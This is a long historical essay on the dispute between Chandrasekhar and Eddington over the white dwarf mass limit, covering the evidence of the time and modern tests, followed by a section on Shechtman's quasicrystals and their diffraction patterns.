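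Eddington opened by joking that he did not know whether he would get out of the meeting alive, because his paper argued that relativistic degeneracy does not exist. He complained that Chandrasekhar had used a formula accepted for five years to bring back the difficulty that Fowler had removed. Under that formula, a heavy star would "at last find peace" only when its light could no longer escape, and Eddington wanted "a law of Nature to prevent a star from behaving in this absurd way". He found no fault in the mathematics but objected to mixing relativity with non-relativistic quantum theory, joking that he did not regard "the offspring of such a union as born in lawful wedlock". He was satisfied that a complete theory would bring back the older formula.

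Eddington's wedlock joke contains a real objection, but his call for a law of nature only expresses a wish. An attentive listener could have told the two apart without knowing any quantum theory, and could also have noticed how much Eddington conceded. He said that the mathematics was sound and that the formula was the accepted one, so he knew he was attacking a consensus.

The President said that Eddington's arguments would need careful weighing before anyone could discuss them, and the meeting moved on. Neither Chandrasekhar nor anyone who might have defended him had a chance to reply.

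According to *Chandrasekhar and the history of astronomy*, most of the audience left thinking that Chandrasekhar had made a simple mistake in his calculations. *The Observatory* printed the speeches, not the audience's impressions, so this claim probably comes from someone's memory. It fits poorly with what Eddington said about the mathematics, but it may still be true, because people can easily remember a joke and forget the concession just before it.

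### Paris and Harvard

In mid-July 1935 about 300 astronomers from 33 countries met in Paris for the General Assembly of the International Astronomical Union. The best-known story about the congress comes from *Oral history interview with S. Chandrasekhar* (Chandrasekhar, 1977), part of the same series of conversations with Weart. Chandrasekhar remembered Eddington speaking for an hour, criticising his work and making it into a joke. Chandrasekhar sent a note to the American astronomer Henry Norris Russell, who was chairing, saying he wished to reply. Russell wrote back "I prefer that you didn't", and Chandrasekhar had to sit there while the audience looked at him with pity.

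The account of the two notes is a memory recalled 42 years later. A 1935 report of the congress, written by the British astronomer William McCrea for *The Observatory*, describes Chandrasekhar speaking at length. He drew attention to some curves he had recently calculated. He then explained what would happen in the centres of massive stars if energy there turned into pairs of electrons and positrons, and why theorists needed to know the masses of Wolf-Rayet stars, which are very hot and bright.

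McCrea's report is consistent with the story about Russell, since Chandrasekhar could have spoken on all those subjects and still have been refused a reply on the one that mattered most to him. But it does rule out the version in which the congress kept him from speaking at all. Russell may have felt that a young man who had already spoken at some length had had his share of the time. He also preferred to keep scientific quarrels private. If Chandrasekhar remembered correctly, the astronomers in that room heard Eddington argue his case for an hour and didn't hear a reply.

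*The Scientific Monthly* printed the text of Eddington's Harvard lecture in November 1936, so there is no need to rely on anyone's memory of it. Harvard had invited him to speak at its 300th anniversary celebrations. He repeated his complaint that Chandrasekhar had undone Fowler's work, and said that a heavy star would now go on contracting "until heaven knows what becomes of it". He added that this did not worry Chandrasekhar, who "seemed to like the stars to behave that way". Eddington called it "stellar buffoonery", and said that his objection to it was enough to show that something was wrong with the formula.

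The Harvard passage is nastier than anything in the London report. In January 1935 Eddington had called the stars' behaviour absurd, and at Harvard he made Chandrasekhar sound fond of the absurdity. It is also a weaker argument, because Eddington drops the wedlock objection and relies on the absurdity alone.

*Empire of the Stars*, the Publishers Weekly notice of Miller's book, wrongly places the phrase "stellar buffoonery" at the 1935 meeting and also gives the wrong year for Chandrasekhar's Nobel Prize. Moving the phrase there makes a better scene, because Eddington then delivers his worst insult to Chandrasekhar's face.

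### What Chandrasekhar wrote at the time

On 20 March 1935, about ten weeks after the London meeting, Chandrasekhar wrote to the Indian physicist K. S. Krishnan from Copenhagen. He said he got the utmost sympathy for his work in Cambridge, and that Fowler, Eddington and Dirac were "all extremely kind and encouraging" and spent much time helping him with difficulties. He added that the thought of having to leave soon made him very unhappy. Mallik (2006) quoted this passage in a letter to Physics Today, *Creating the measure of Chandrasekhar's life*, to counter Miller's much darker picture of those years.

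It is striking evidence, although Chandrasekhar had a reason to sound cheerful. He was trying to persuade Krishnan to visit Europe, and he had praised Cambridge to him just as warmly in August 1934, before the trouble started. Still, he could have praised Cambridge without naming Eddington. In another letter, dated 26 June 1935 and printed in Triveni Journal, he told a friend in India that he felt homesick "for the first time in months". This is a small clue, but someone who had been miserable since January would be unlikely to write that.

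Miller (2006), in a letter with the same title as Mallik's, argues that Chandrasekhar never recovered from the episode and only pretended in public to have put it behind him. He bases this on Chandrasekhar's diaries, letters and friends. As a historian, he distrusts what people say about themselves in interviews, and he accuses Wali of believing everything Chandrasekhar told him. That distrust is reasonable, but Miller's main evidence is a diary entry from 1975. In it Chandrasekhar remembers seeing Eddington across a Cambridge street during his own first year there, smoking his pipe and looking confident and serene. Forty-five years later, Chandrasekhar had all the honours Eddington had held then, but he did not have Eddington's serenity.

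The entry is sad, but it does not mention the dispute. In a reply printed with Miller's letter, Wali (2006) says that Chandrasekhar repeated the passage to him word for word and that they discussed it intensely. Wali concluded that the unhappiness had little or nothing to do with Eddington. He also denies that he lacked access to the papers, saying he interviewed more than fifty people besides Chandrasekhar. Neither Miller nor Wali can really settle what made Chandrasekhar unhappy forty years after the event.

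There is better evidence that the two men stayed on good terms. Eddington took Chandrasekhar to the tennis finals at Wimbledon in 1935. The finals fall in early July, so this was probably just before the attack in Paris. In 1936, after Chandrasekhar's marriage, Eddington invited him to his rooms, suggested that for once they not talk about science, and described his poor childhood and his loneliness. Then he brought out a map of England on which he had marked every route he had cycled, and said that Chandrasekhar was the first person to see it.

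Chandrasekhar himself recalled the map. Miller insists that there was very little warmth between him and Eddington, but accepts that the tennis and the bicycle rides happened. In *Postscript on Chandra and Eddington*, the physicist B. S. Chandrasekhar (2007), who had no part in the quarrel, recalls hearing his namesake tell an audience in the 1980s about something "his good friend Eddington" once said.

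### The physicists' private verdict

Soon after the January meeting, Chandrasekhar wrote to his friend Léon Rosenfeld in Copenhagen. He predicted a long period of stress and confusion, and hoped that somebody like Niels Bohr would "authoritatively make a pronouncement in the matter". He was already planning a technical answer, but he could see that astronomers would have trouble judging it, so he wanted support from someone as eminent as Eddington.

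Rosenfeld took the problem to Bohr and reported that the two of them were "absolutely unable to see any meaning in Eddington's statements" and that the question seemed quite simple. Chandrasekhar then sent them Eddington's manuscript, and they passed it on to Wolfgang Pauli, the discoverer of the exclusion principle. According to MacTutor, they all agreed with Chandrasekhar but would not enter the dispute, saying they were too busy.

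The correspondence, which Wali used for his 1982 article, runs from January to July 1935. It is therefore excellent evidence of what these physicists thought at the time, without relying on their later claims that they had known Eddington was wrong. It also suggests that they kept quiet because they found his objection meaningless and the question simple, so a public answer seemed a waste of time. But astronomers who couldn't follow the argument needed one, and all they could see was that Bohr and Pauli had not objected.

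Goldman counts agreement among other experts as one of the clues a novice can use. In 1935 the best-qualified people in the world agreed with Chandrasekhar, but they said so in private letters. Møller, Peierls and Rosenfeld did take his side in print, but none of them was eminent enough to make an astronomer reconsider Eddington's view.

Fowler knew both men well, and his position was the most awkward. When Chandrasekhar saw him the morning after the meeting, Fowler told him, by Wali's account, not to worry because Eddington was wrong. But Miller points out that Fowler, in his 1936 textbook, mentioned Eddington's disagreement in a footnote without saying that he rejected it. Wali puts this down to Eddington's prestige, which made people unwilling to say openly that he was wrong. That may well be true of Fowler, but we can't infer his motive from the footnote.

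### McCrea's admission

Only one member of the London audience, McCrea, left a plain account of why he did nothing. When Wali asked him in November 1979 for his memories of the meeting, McCrea replied that his instinct had told him Eddington might be right, and that he had found the arguments superficially satisfying. He added, "since they satisfied Eddington, I confess that I was content to let it go".

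McCrea was writing almost 45 years later, when he knew how the dispute had ended, and people in that position usually make their own part look better. He could easily have claimed to have had doubts all along. Instead he admitted something that did him no credit, so he is probably telling the truth.

McCrea gives two reasons in his answer. He leaned towards Eddington's conclusion before he had examined the arguments, and he then took Eddington's satisfaction as a substitute for examining them. Without the first reason, the second might not have been enough. If Eddington had claimed that stars shrink for ever and Chandrasekhar had denied it, McCrea might have checked the arguments himself. McCrea was also only one member of the audience, and a mathematically able one. Others may have deferred more than he did, or paid no attention.

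Wali has changed his emphasis on how much Eddington's prestige mattered. In 1982 he blamed ridicule. The next year Herbert Jehle, a physicist in Munich, complained in Physics Today that this was ordinary scientific life blown out of proportion, and Wali answered that Eddington's reputation had greatly influenced other people's thinking. By 2006 he was writing that Chandrasekhar "did not have to fight for recognition", and that astronomy's dependence on observation had held new theories back. These positions don't flatly contradict each other, because physicists could have accepted the limit while astronomers waited. But Wali was arguing with a defender of Eddington in 1983 and a fierce critic of him in 2006, and each time he emphasized the opposite side.

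### An evening in Cambridge, 1939

Chandrasekhar moved to the United States in 1937. In the summer of 1939 he stopped in Cambridge on his way to a conference in Paris, and at dinner in college he sat with Eddington, Paul Dirac and the young physicist Maurice Pryce. Pryce invited Chandrasekhar to join them in his rooms afterwards to talk with Eddington about relativistic degeneracy.

Pryce began by setting out Eddington's argument in his own words, so that Eddington could be sure Pryce had understood it. When Pryce finished, Eddington said that the account was entirely fair and accurate, and asked what the dispute was about. Pryce turned to Dirac and asked whether he agreed with any of it. Dirac said "No," and Pryce said he didn't either.

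Eddington was furious. It was the only time Chandrasekhar ever saw him really angry. He got up and paced about, saying "This matter is not for joking!", and for the next hour or so he did all the talking. He found fault with the summary he had just approved.

The next day Eddington told Chandrasekhar how disappointed he was that Dirac did not understand the implications of his own theory of the electron. Chandrasekhar didn't respond to this, but asked how much of Eddington's fundamental theory, the grand system he was then working on, depended on his ideas about relativistic degeneracy. "Why, all of it!" said Eddington. Eddington asked why he wanted to know, and Chandrasekhar replied that he was only sorry. Chandrasekhar later admitted that this was not polite, but by then Eddington's supreme self-confidence had enraged him.

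All this comes from Chandrasekhar's account in Miller's book. The dialogue is suspiciously neat, and Chandrasekhar was not a neutral witness, since he was describing an evening that went badly for his old opponent. The substance is much more reliable than the wording. Dirac and Pryce's later paper with Peierls confirms that they rejected Eddington's argument.

Pryce's method was good. In the published exchanges, each side kept saying that it could not follow the other or had been misunderstood. Pryce ruled out both complaints by getting Eddington to approve the summary first. Eddington then had to find a mistake in Dirac's reasoning or withdraw his approval. He withdrew it, which even a listener who knew no physics could have noticed.

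### Why Eddington would not give way

Eddington's tone and his persistence probably need separate explanations. His tone in the dispute was normal for him. Some years earlier he had told the Royal Astronomical Society that he had not read a paper by Milne and hardly needed to, since it would be absurd to pretend that Milne had "the remotest chance of being right". He then said much the same in print. He was as rough with James Jeans, another leading British astrophysicist. Chandrasekhar's doctoral examination had also turned into an argument between the two examiners, Eddington and Fowler. Jehle quoted Chandrasekhar as saying that it was easy to disagree with Eddington about science, because he would never think ill of you for it.

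A taste for rough debate explains the jokes, but it doesn't explain why Eddington kept attacking the formula until 1940, after physicists had repeatedly answered him. His fundamental theory is a better candidate. He hoped to unite relativity with quantum theory and derive the constants of physics from simple numerical relations, and he came to see this as the crowning achievement of his life. According to MacTutor, accepting Chandrasekhar's result would have destroyed the theory, and if Eddington really said "all of it", he believed so too.

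That remark is a memory, but the explanation also has support from Eddington's published work. The physicist Werner Israel worked through what Eddington published from 1923 onwards and concluded that he had gradually become so attached to his own definitions of matter and its properties that he could not imagine the relativistic formula describing anything real. On this account, Eddington need not have been protecting his reputation, since he may have sincerely thought that his theory proved the formula wrong.

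Both versions are hard to reconcile with the dates. Eddington had submitted Stoner's paper containing the same formula in 1932, when his own ideas were already well developed. It is plausible, though only a guess, that he did not work out the conflict until Chandrasekhar's detailed results forced him to think about heavy stars. Miller also suggests that Eddington was homosexual, at a time when the law made this dangerous, and that the strain of concealment left him less able to bear a threat to his life's work. Wali replies that there is no evidence that this explains his scientific behaviour. It also does not explain why the attack came in 1935.

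Miller also attributes Chandrasekhar's treatment to racism, a clash of cultures and British colonialism. Reviewers took up the idea, and Davies, in *Literary Review*, presented Eddington as personifying the social prejudices of 1930s England. Wali rejects this explanation and says that Chandrasekhar never felt discriminated against in England. He points out that Eddington and Milne were responsible for Chandrasekhar's election to fellowships of Trinity College and the Royal Society, and that Chandrasekhar lectured at Cambridge at the height of the dispute. *Chandrasekhar and the history of astronomy* reports that Matthew Stanley, who wrote a book on Eddington, has "pretty firmly ruled out" racial prejudice as Eddington's motive.

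Miller has one good document, a 1936 letter in which Chandrasekhar told his father that there was "some prejudice giving Indians a definite appointment" at Cambridge. Because the letter was private and written at the time, it should count for more than what Chandrasekhar told a biographer in old age. Wali's reply does not mention it. He says only that Chandrasekhar did not seek a post at Cambridge and that, as far as he knows, none was available. Miller says that there were posts and nobody offered Chandrasekhar one.

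But the letter is about the university's appointments, not about Eddington, who had supported Chandrasekhar's career and had been just as scornful of Milne. There is very little evidence that Eddington attacked the formula out of prejudice. Prejudice is more convincing as part of the reason the attack was hard to resist. Milne was an Englishman with a chair at Oxford, and when Eddington mocked him, he answered in print that Eddington had dug himself into a trench and would not make the effort to climb out. Chandrasekhar was 24, held a temporary fellowship, and believed that Cambridge was reluctant to give an Indian a permanent job, so he was in no position to write like that about Eddington.

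## Published reactions and telescope observations of white dwarfs

Later in life Chandrasekhar complained that nobody had been bold enough to say openly that Eddington was wrong. In a 2010 study in *Annals of Science*, the astrophysicist François Wesemael compared this complaint with what people had published. He concluded that the printed response to Chandrasekhar from 1935 to about 1965 was, if anything, rather favourable. He thought that astronomers who hesitated did so largely because no observation could distinguish between the two theories.

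Wesemael examined research papers, reviews, textbooks, popular articles and some letters. Most of the authors wrote before anyone knew how the dispute would end. But the method misses anyone who deferred to Eddington and wrote nothing. Silence is also hard to interpret, because it can also mean disagreement. When Chandrasekhar edited the *Astrophysical Journal*, he thought the best response to a misguided paper was to ignore it.

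### What astronomers and physicists printed

Nauenberg (2011), citing Wesemael's study, says in *Placing Chandra's work in historical context* that Henry Norris Russell evaluated Chandrasekhar's theory positively within four months. Wali (2011) replies in *Placing Chandra's work in historical context (Unabridged)* that Russell's account in the July 1935 *Scientific American* warned readers about Eddington's criticism. They are probably describing the same article. Russell could easily have praised the theory and included the warning, since anyone explaining a new theory to the public would mention that the leading man in the field rejected it.

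In 1935 Gerard Kuiper, a Dutch astronomer then working at the Lick Observatory in California, studied a newly found white dwarf called AC +70°8247. According to Nauenberg, he showed that it strongly favoured Chandrasekhar. Kuiper estimated a surface temperature of 28,000 degrees from the star's colour. A star that hot and faint had to be tiny, about half the Earth's diameter. Under Eddington's rule, a white dwarf of that size made of helium or carbon would need the mass of about 21 Suns. Chandrasekhar's relation gave Kuiper a mass of 2.8 Suns. That is above the usual limit of 1.43, but the limit for pure hydrogen is 5.7, so Kuiper must have assumed that the star contained a lot of hydrogen.

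Wesemael's other examples include Bengt Strömgren, who reviewed the theory of stellar interiors in 1937. He later called Chandrasekhar's 1939 book "a very valuable handbook for the astrophysicist", as MacTutor records. The German physicist Friedrich Hund reviewed the behaviour of matter at very high pressures in 1936, and the American physicist Robert Marshak calculated the internal temperatures of white dwarfs in 1940. Hund and Marshak are weaker evidence here than the prominent astronomers Russell, Kuiper and Strömgren, because nobody doubts that physicists accepted relativistic degeneracy.

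Some evidence, however, suggests that the controversy continued into the 1950s. Letters between the physicist Erwin Schrödinger and the cosmologist Georges Lemaître suggest that doubts remained in 1950, and Eddington's biographer Alice Vibert Douglas called the controversy a live issue in 1956. In 1953 the French astrophysicist Évry Schatzman asked the physicist David Bohm for help in answering Eddington. But Schatzman already agreed with Chandrasekhar and wanted help with the electrical forces in dense matter, a real gap in the theory.

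Nauenberg himself had blamed Eddington's "enormous prestige" in 2008, before Wesemael's study came out. Wali still maintained in 2011 that Eddington's authority had prevailed and that people, especially astronomers, were suspicious of Chandrasekhar's work. He may be right about the mood in 1935, but the claim that astronomers sided with Eddington for decades doesn't fit what they published. Several used or recommended Chandrasekhar's theory within a few years, though they rarely told Eddington in public that he was wrong.

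### Why telescopes could not decide

*Asteroseismology across the HR diagram* quotes Eddington's 1926 warning that it would be unwise to trust scientific inference far when it becomes "divorced from opportunity for observational test". The obvious test was to measure the mass and radius of several white dwarfs, because the two theories predict different radii for the same mass. The difference grows as the mass approaches the limit.

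Astronomers could measure a white dwarf's mass directly only if it had a companion, by observing how each star's gravity moved the other. They calculated its radius from its distance, brightness and temperature. In *The Density of the White Dwarf A. C. + 70° 8247* (1937), the Estonian astronomer Öpik named just two well-determined cases, Sirius B and the star now usually called 40 Eridani B. He gave their densities as 30,000 and 50,000 grams per cubic centimetre.

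Those densities were far too low. The modern figure for Sirius B is between two and three tonnes per cubic centimetre, nearly a hundred times Öpik's. The error matters because the two pressure formulas agree closely at low density. At 30,000 grams per cubic centimetre, the exact pressure is only about 2 per cent below the slow-electron value. Even at the centre of such a star, which is about six times as dense as the average, the difference is 6 or 7 per cent. Nobody in the 1930s could measure a white dwarf precisely enough to detect a difference that small.

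The test was harder still because nobody knew how much hydrogen white dwarfs contained, and one of pure hydrogen would be about three times as wide as a helium one of the same mass. *New Star Discovered*, a newspaper article of July 1936 in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, gives the then-current figures for Sirius B as four-fifths of the Sun's mass and a diameter of about 22,000 miles. These figures fit Eddington's rule if a little under half of the star is hydrogen, and Chandrasekhar's if the share is slightly higher.

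Kuiper's star looked more promising because it seemed so small, but it had no companion. The newspaper explained that Kuiper had therefore taken its mass from a formula by "an Indian mathematician". The figure of 2.8 solar masses thus came from Chandrasekhar's theory and could not be used to test it. Öpik then disputed the star's temperature. Kuiper had compared its colour with that of a distant star, 10 Lacertae, which he assumed interstellar dust had not reddened. Öpik thought dust had reddened 10 Lacertae, and lowered the estimated temperature of the white dwarf to 11,700 degrees. A cooler star must be larger to give out the same light, so his estimate of the density was nearly 500 times lower than Kuiper's and no longer exceptional.

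Schatzman made the same circular comparison in 1958. Early in his book on white dwarfs he said that every published mass except those of Sirius B and 40 Eridani B came from Chandrasekhar's relation, but he later included some of the derived masses when he compared theory with observation. Menzel, Bhatnagar and Sen repeated the mistake in a 1963 textbook. The derived masses fell near the predicted curve because they had been calculated from it. As late as 1982 Wali wrote that the measured masses fitted the curve "without a single exception", a claim Wesemael calls wildly optimistic.

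A reader who saw such a graph would have taken it for independent confirmation of the theory. The theory was correct, but the graph didn't support it, and a reader could find that out only by checking where each mass came from.

### Adams's redshift and van Maanen's star

Astronomers could also check the size of Sirius B by measuring its gravitational redshift. Light loses energy as it escapes a star's gravity, so its wavelength increases and the lines in its spectrum move towards the red. Astronomers express this redshift as the speed at which a receding star would show the same shift. The redshift is proportional to the star's mass divided by its radius. For the Sun it is 0.64 kilometres per second, and for a white dwarf it should be many times larger.

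Eddington wrote to Walter Adams at the Mount Wilson Observatory in 1924 and predicted a gravitational redshift of about 28.5 kilometres per second for Sirius B. Adams reported 23 the next year. In *The internal constitution of the stars* (1926), Eddington revised his prediction to 20. He also subtracted 4.3 from Adams's figure to correct for the orbital motion of the two stars, which left 19. In his view Adams had "killed two birds with one stone", by testing Einstein's theory and by showing that matter 2,000 times denser than platinum exists.

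*The gravitational redshift of Sirius B* (Joyce, Barstow and colleagues, 2018) gives a modern value of 80.65 ± 0.77 kilometres per second. Adams's and Eddington's values were both too low by a factor of about three or four, and they agreed because of two separate mistakes. Eddington used a radius about three times too large. According to Einstein Online's *Gravitational redshift and White Dwarf stars*, about half the light Adams studied came from the much brighter Sirius A.

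Adams knew about the stray light and tried to correct for it. One hydrogen line seemed to be an equal mixture of light from the two stars, so the measured shift had to be roughly doubled. Eddington called this correction unsatisfactory. He relied more on another line, which he thought had practically no interference, and said that he did not like to accept the result too hastily until specialists had had time to challenge it. His caution was sensible, but few people seem to have challenged the result. A note in the English edition of Einstein's popular book on relativity, reprinted in the Collected Papers of Albert Einstein, says that Adams had "definitely established" the shift.

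Adams knew what Eddington expected before publishing his measurement. Nothing suggests he was dishonest, but it is easy to stop looking for errors once a difficult measurement gives the expected answer. Nobody could repeat the measurement from 1930 to 1950 because the two stars were too close together in the sky. Joyce and colleagues describe the first good remeasurement, made in 1971, which gave 89 ± 16 kilometres per second.

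An accurate measurement in 1925 could have helped to settle the later dispute. For a white dwarf with the mass of Sirius B and no hydrogen, Eddington's rule gives a redshift of about 51 kilometres per second and Chandrasekhar's gives about 83. Adding hydrogen makes the star larger and lowers both figures, so Eddington could not have explained a shift of 81 kilometres per second by assuming that the star contained hydrogen. Adams's figure instead supported the overestimated radius and the correspondingly low density, at which the two theories were almost indistinguishable.

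Van Maanen's star, a white dwarf with no companion, caused the opposite problem because its spectral lines seemed to have a very large shift. *The internal constitution of the stars* had already pointed out that astronomers cannot separate an isolated star's gravitational shift from the shift caused by its motion. Those who attributed the shift to gravity calculated a very large mass. Kuiper's estimates ranged from 1.9 to 2.6 solar masses, and Chandrasekhar's own 1939 book gave 3.4 because he assumed a larger radius.

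All these figures are above 1.43 solar masses, but they did not refute Chandrasekhar's theory, because a star of 3.4 solar masses could stay below the limit if more than half of it was hydrogen. A sceptic could still fairly have pointed to van Maanen's star as an apparent exception. Eddington counted it, with Sirius B and 40 Eridani B, among the three white dwarfs with more or less satisfactory data. Modern measurements put the mass of van Maanen's star at about two-thirds of the Sun's.

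An astronomer in 1939 could reasonably have suspended judgement because the observations were inconclusive. But the lack of a telescope test did not make the two theories equally likely, since only Chandrasekhar's rested on physics already tested in the laboratory.

### Did Eddington delay the study of black holes?

According to the description of *Empire of the Stars* on Arthur Miller's website, Eddington's ridicule hindered astrophysics for nearly forty years. Miller is more careful in an extract from the book on AbeBooks, where he attributes a forty-year delay in accepting black holes to a combination of factors, including the different outlooks of physicists and astrophysicists and a clash of cultures.

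Eddington probably did slow some work. Wali says that Eddington's attacks made Chandrasekhar stop publishing his research on white dwarfs, and that Robert Oppenheimer and George Volkoff took up a related problem four years later. Almeida (2020), in *Stellar equilibrium vs. gravitational collapse*, argues that Eddington had also encouraged a general assumption that something must always hold a star up. She says that all the ingredients for predicting collapse were available by 1934, but nobody combined them until 1939.

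Eddington's continued rejection of the mass limit did not stop Oppenheimer and his student Hartland Snyder from calculating in 1939 that a heavy enough star would collapse and cut itself off from the outside world. Western physicists then largely ignored their paper for almost two decades, most of which came after Eddington's death in 1944. Almeida points out that the paper appeared on 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland. Few physicists worked on general relativity, the theory needed to describe the collapse, and nobody had observed a collapsed star. In 1939 Einstein published an argument against such objects. Landau, who had once found the idea ridiculous, promptly accepted Oppenheimer's result.

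At a conference in 1958 the American physicist John Wheeler suggested that a collapsing star might radiate away its excess mass. When Oppenheimer asked why anyone should prefer that to the collapse that followed directly from the theory, Wheeler said he found the collapse "very difficult to believe". He later became the leading advocate of black holes and popularised the name. His first reaction was much like Eddington's, and he would probably have had it without Eddington's authority.

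Chandrasekhar himself suggested in 1935 that heavy stars shed matter until they are light enough to become white dwarfs. MacTutor calls this pure speculation, but the idea lasted for more than twenty years. In 1941 the physicists George Gamow and Mario Schoenberg described a collapse that would probably stop only when the star had driven off enough material. As late as 1963, Fred Hoyle, William Fowler, Geoffrey Burbidge and Margaret Burbidge called mass ejection the conventional view, but also "no more than superstition".

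Astronomers could therefore accept the mass limit without believing in black holes. Chandrasekhar's suggestion was partly right, since many stars that begin with several times the Sun's mass do lose enough of it to become white dwarfs, but it was a mistake to assume that every star does. Eddington may have caused a few years of delay, but Chandrasekhar's reassuring guess probably did more to keep astronomers from considering stellar collapse in the 1940s and 1950s.

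### Modern tests of the limit

Sirius B now provides the kind of test missing in 1935, though getting it right took a long time. Measurements with the Hubble Space Telescope in 2013 gave a mass about 10 per cent different from the one calculated from the star's orbit. Joyce and colleagues suspected the instrument was at fault. In January 2018 they used Hubble to observe Sirius A and Sirius B within a single orbit of the telescope and compared the same hydrogen line in both, so that any error in the wavelength scale would affect both stars equally and cancel out. They then corrected for the motions of the telescope and the stars, and for Sirius A's own small redshift.

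The result was a mass of 1.017 ± 0.025 Suns, which agrees with the mass from the orbit and with the theoretical relation between mass and radius for a white dwarf made of carbon and oxygen. Under Eddington's rule, the star would be more than 50% wider than it is.

Most white dwarfs have only about 0.6 of the Sun's mass, so few can test the theory close to the limit. One of the heaviest known is ZTF J1901+1458, which is about 135 light years away and probably formed when two white dwarfs merged. Its radius is about 2,660 kilometres, well under half the Earth's. Astronomers give its mass as 1.32 Suns if its core is carbon and oxygen, or 1.29 if it is oxygen and neon. The mass depends on the assumed core because it is calculated from the theory, as Kuiper's mass estimate was in 1935. The radius does not depend on the theory in this way, and Eddington's rule would require a carbon white dwarf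 that small to have a mass of about 37 Suns.

The mass limit of about 1.4 Suns is for a star that does not rotate, according to New World Encyclopedia's *White dwarf*, and rotation can raise it. If a shrinking star keeps its angular momentum, its rotational energy grows as $1/R^2$, while its gravitational energy and the energy of its fast electrons grow only as $1/R$. Rotation can therefore halt a contraction that the electrons cannot. But a star that turns as a solid body loses matter from its equator if it spins too fast, which limits the gain to a few per cent. A much larger gain requires the inside to spin faster than the outside. ZTF J1901+1458 turns once in just under seven minutes, but the centrifugal force at its equator is only about one forty-thousandth of its gravity.

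The energy of a magnetic field trapped in the star grows only as $1/R$, so the field can raise the mass limit but can't remove it. Some theorists have proposed white dwarfs of more than two solar masses with very strong internal fields, but others doubt that such stars would be stable.

Astronomers have also seen a few unusually bright supernovae of the kind that comes from exploding white dwarfs. They estimated from the light that about two solar masses of material exploded, but had not measured the stars' masses beforehand. The original star may have been spinning rapidly, or two white dwarfs may have merged and exploded together. Even if the estimates are right, they do not support Eddington's argument, because neither rotation nor a merger would make fast electrons follow his 5/3 rule.

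## Diffraction experiments and Pauling's rival crystal models

Nobody in the 1930s could bring white dwarf matter into a laboratory, but Shechtman's alloy was easy to make, and other laboratories soon repeated his experiments and saw the same patterns. Shechtman and Horowitz (1986) count about 150 articles on the new material in the first year in *Studies of Icosahedral Quasicrystals*, a progress report that reprints five papers by Shechtman and his collaborators. Pauling also accepted the patterns but disagreed about the arrangement of atoms that produced them, a question that experimenters could test.

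### Why a repeating crystal cannot have fivefold symmetry

Suppose that a periodic crystal looks the same after a turn through some angle θ about an axis. Because the crystal repeats, a matching axis passes through the same point of every unit cell. Look straight down these axes and pick two of them, A and B, that are as close together as any, a distance $a$ apart. Turning the crystal through θ about A moves B to a new place, B′. Turning it through θ the other way about B moves A to A′. Neither turn changes the crystal, so A′ and B′ must be matching points too. They lie on a line parallel to AB, and a little trigonometry gives the distance between them:

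$$A'B' = a\,|1 - 2\cos\theta|$$

In a periodic crystal this distance must be a whole multiple of $a$, or zero if the two points coincide, so $2\cos\theta$ must be a whole number. It is −2 for half a turn, −1 for a third, 0 for a quarter and 1 for a sixth. For a fifth of a turn it is 0.618, and A′ and B′ would be only 0.382$a$ apart, closer than the supposed closest pair. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Discovery of Quasicrystals* (2011) illustrates this proof by repeating the construction. Each step produces a closer pair, until fivefold axes fill the whole plane and leave no room for a unit cell.

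### The pattern of 8 April 1982

Shechtman was studying thin ribbons of aluminium in which about one atom in seven was manganese. The molten metal had frozen so fast that the atoms had no time to settle into their usual crystals. Some grains looked unusually dark in the microscope because they scattered so many electrons out of the beam. He photographed the diffraction pattern of one and got the ring of ten spots that puzzled him.

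The spacing of the spots was also unusual. In an ordinary crystal, a row of spots leading out from the centre is evenly spaced, at distances 1, 2, 3 and so on. In Shechtman's pattern, the bright spots lay at 1, 1.618, 2.618 and so on, each distance 1.618 times the one before. Places two or three times as far out as a bright spot had only a faint spot or none. The number 1.618 is the golden ratio, written τ, and it equals $2\cos 36^\circ$. It follows from fivefold symmetry, because the positions of diffraction spots add like arrows drawn from the centre, and two arrows of length 1 that point 72° apart add up to an arrow of length 1.618.

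He then tilted the grain and found more patterns with fivefold symmetry, and others with threefold and twofold symmetry. Together they gave six fivefold axes, ten threefold and fifteen twofold, at the same angles as in an icosahedron, a solid with twenty triangular faces. Any explanation had to account for all these patterns and the angles between them, which is much harder than accounting for one ring of ten spots.

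### How order without repetition gives sharp spots

Crystallographers thought that only a repeating structure could give sharp spots. Cahn (2001), in *Quasicrystals*, shows why this is wrong with a very short formula:

$$f(x) = \cos x + \cos bx$$

We can think of $f$ as the density of atoms along a line. It is the sum of two waves. A diffraction pattern is roughly a list of the waves that make up the density, with a sharp spot for each, so this density gives two sharp spots whatever the value of $b$.

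Whether the sum repeats depends on $b$. It repeats only if a whole number of cycles of the first wave takes up exactly the same length as a whole number of cycles of the second, which means that $b$ must be a ratio of whole numbers. With $b = 3/2$, the sum repeats every two cycles of the first wave. With $b = τ$ it never repeats, because the golden ratio is not a ratio of whole numbers. After 13 cycles of the first wave, the second has completed 21.03, and after 34 it has completed 55.01. If you go far enough, you can find stretches that match as closely as you like, but never exactly.

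Real quasicrystals contain many more waves, but a few basic lengths are enough to build them all. Crystallographers label each spot of an ordinary crystal with three whole numbers, one for each direction in space. For Shechtman's alloy they need six, because the position along each direction is a whole number plus another whole number times τ. This can also be seen geometrically. The function $\cos x + \cos y$ repeats regularly over a flat plane, and its values along the line $y = bx$ are exactly the values of $f$. In the same way, mathematicians can treat an icosahedral quasicrystal as a three-dimensional slice through a structure that repeats in six dimensions.

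Levine and Steinhardt proposed a theory of solids with this kind of order in December 1984. They worked out which symmetries a quasicrystal could have and calculated the diffraction pattern of an ideal icosahedral one. According to Physics Today's *Nobel Prize in Chemistry honors the discovery of quasicrystals*, Shechtman's measured pattern nearly matched one they had already computed. They hadn't seen his photograph, so they couldn't have adjusted the calculation to fit it, which makes the match stronger evidence than one made afterwards.

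Crystallographers also had a partial precedent for Shechtman's alloy. In 1927 one of them inferred that cold-worked metals contain a periodic distortion out of step with the underlying lattice, so the structure as a whole never exactly repeats. But such a solid is still a slightly distorted periodic crystal with ordinary symmetry, whereas Shechtman's alloy had no underlying periodic crystal.

### Testing for twins

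Cahn first thought Shechtman was looking at a fivefold twin, which cubic crystals often form. Neighbouring crystals in the twin share a plane, and each crystal fills a wedge of 70.53°, the angle whose cosine is one third. Five wedges make 352.64°, which leaves a gap of 7.36°. The crystals can close the gap by stretching slightly, or extra material can fill it. A careful metallurgist who saw a ring of ten spots from an aluminium alloy would have thought of twinning first.

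Five twins should give five overlapping patterns, each with its own evenly spaced rows of spots, but Shechtman's pattern had no such rows. The photograph was in the 1984 paper, so a non-expert could have checked this with a ruler.

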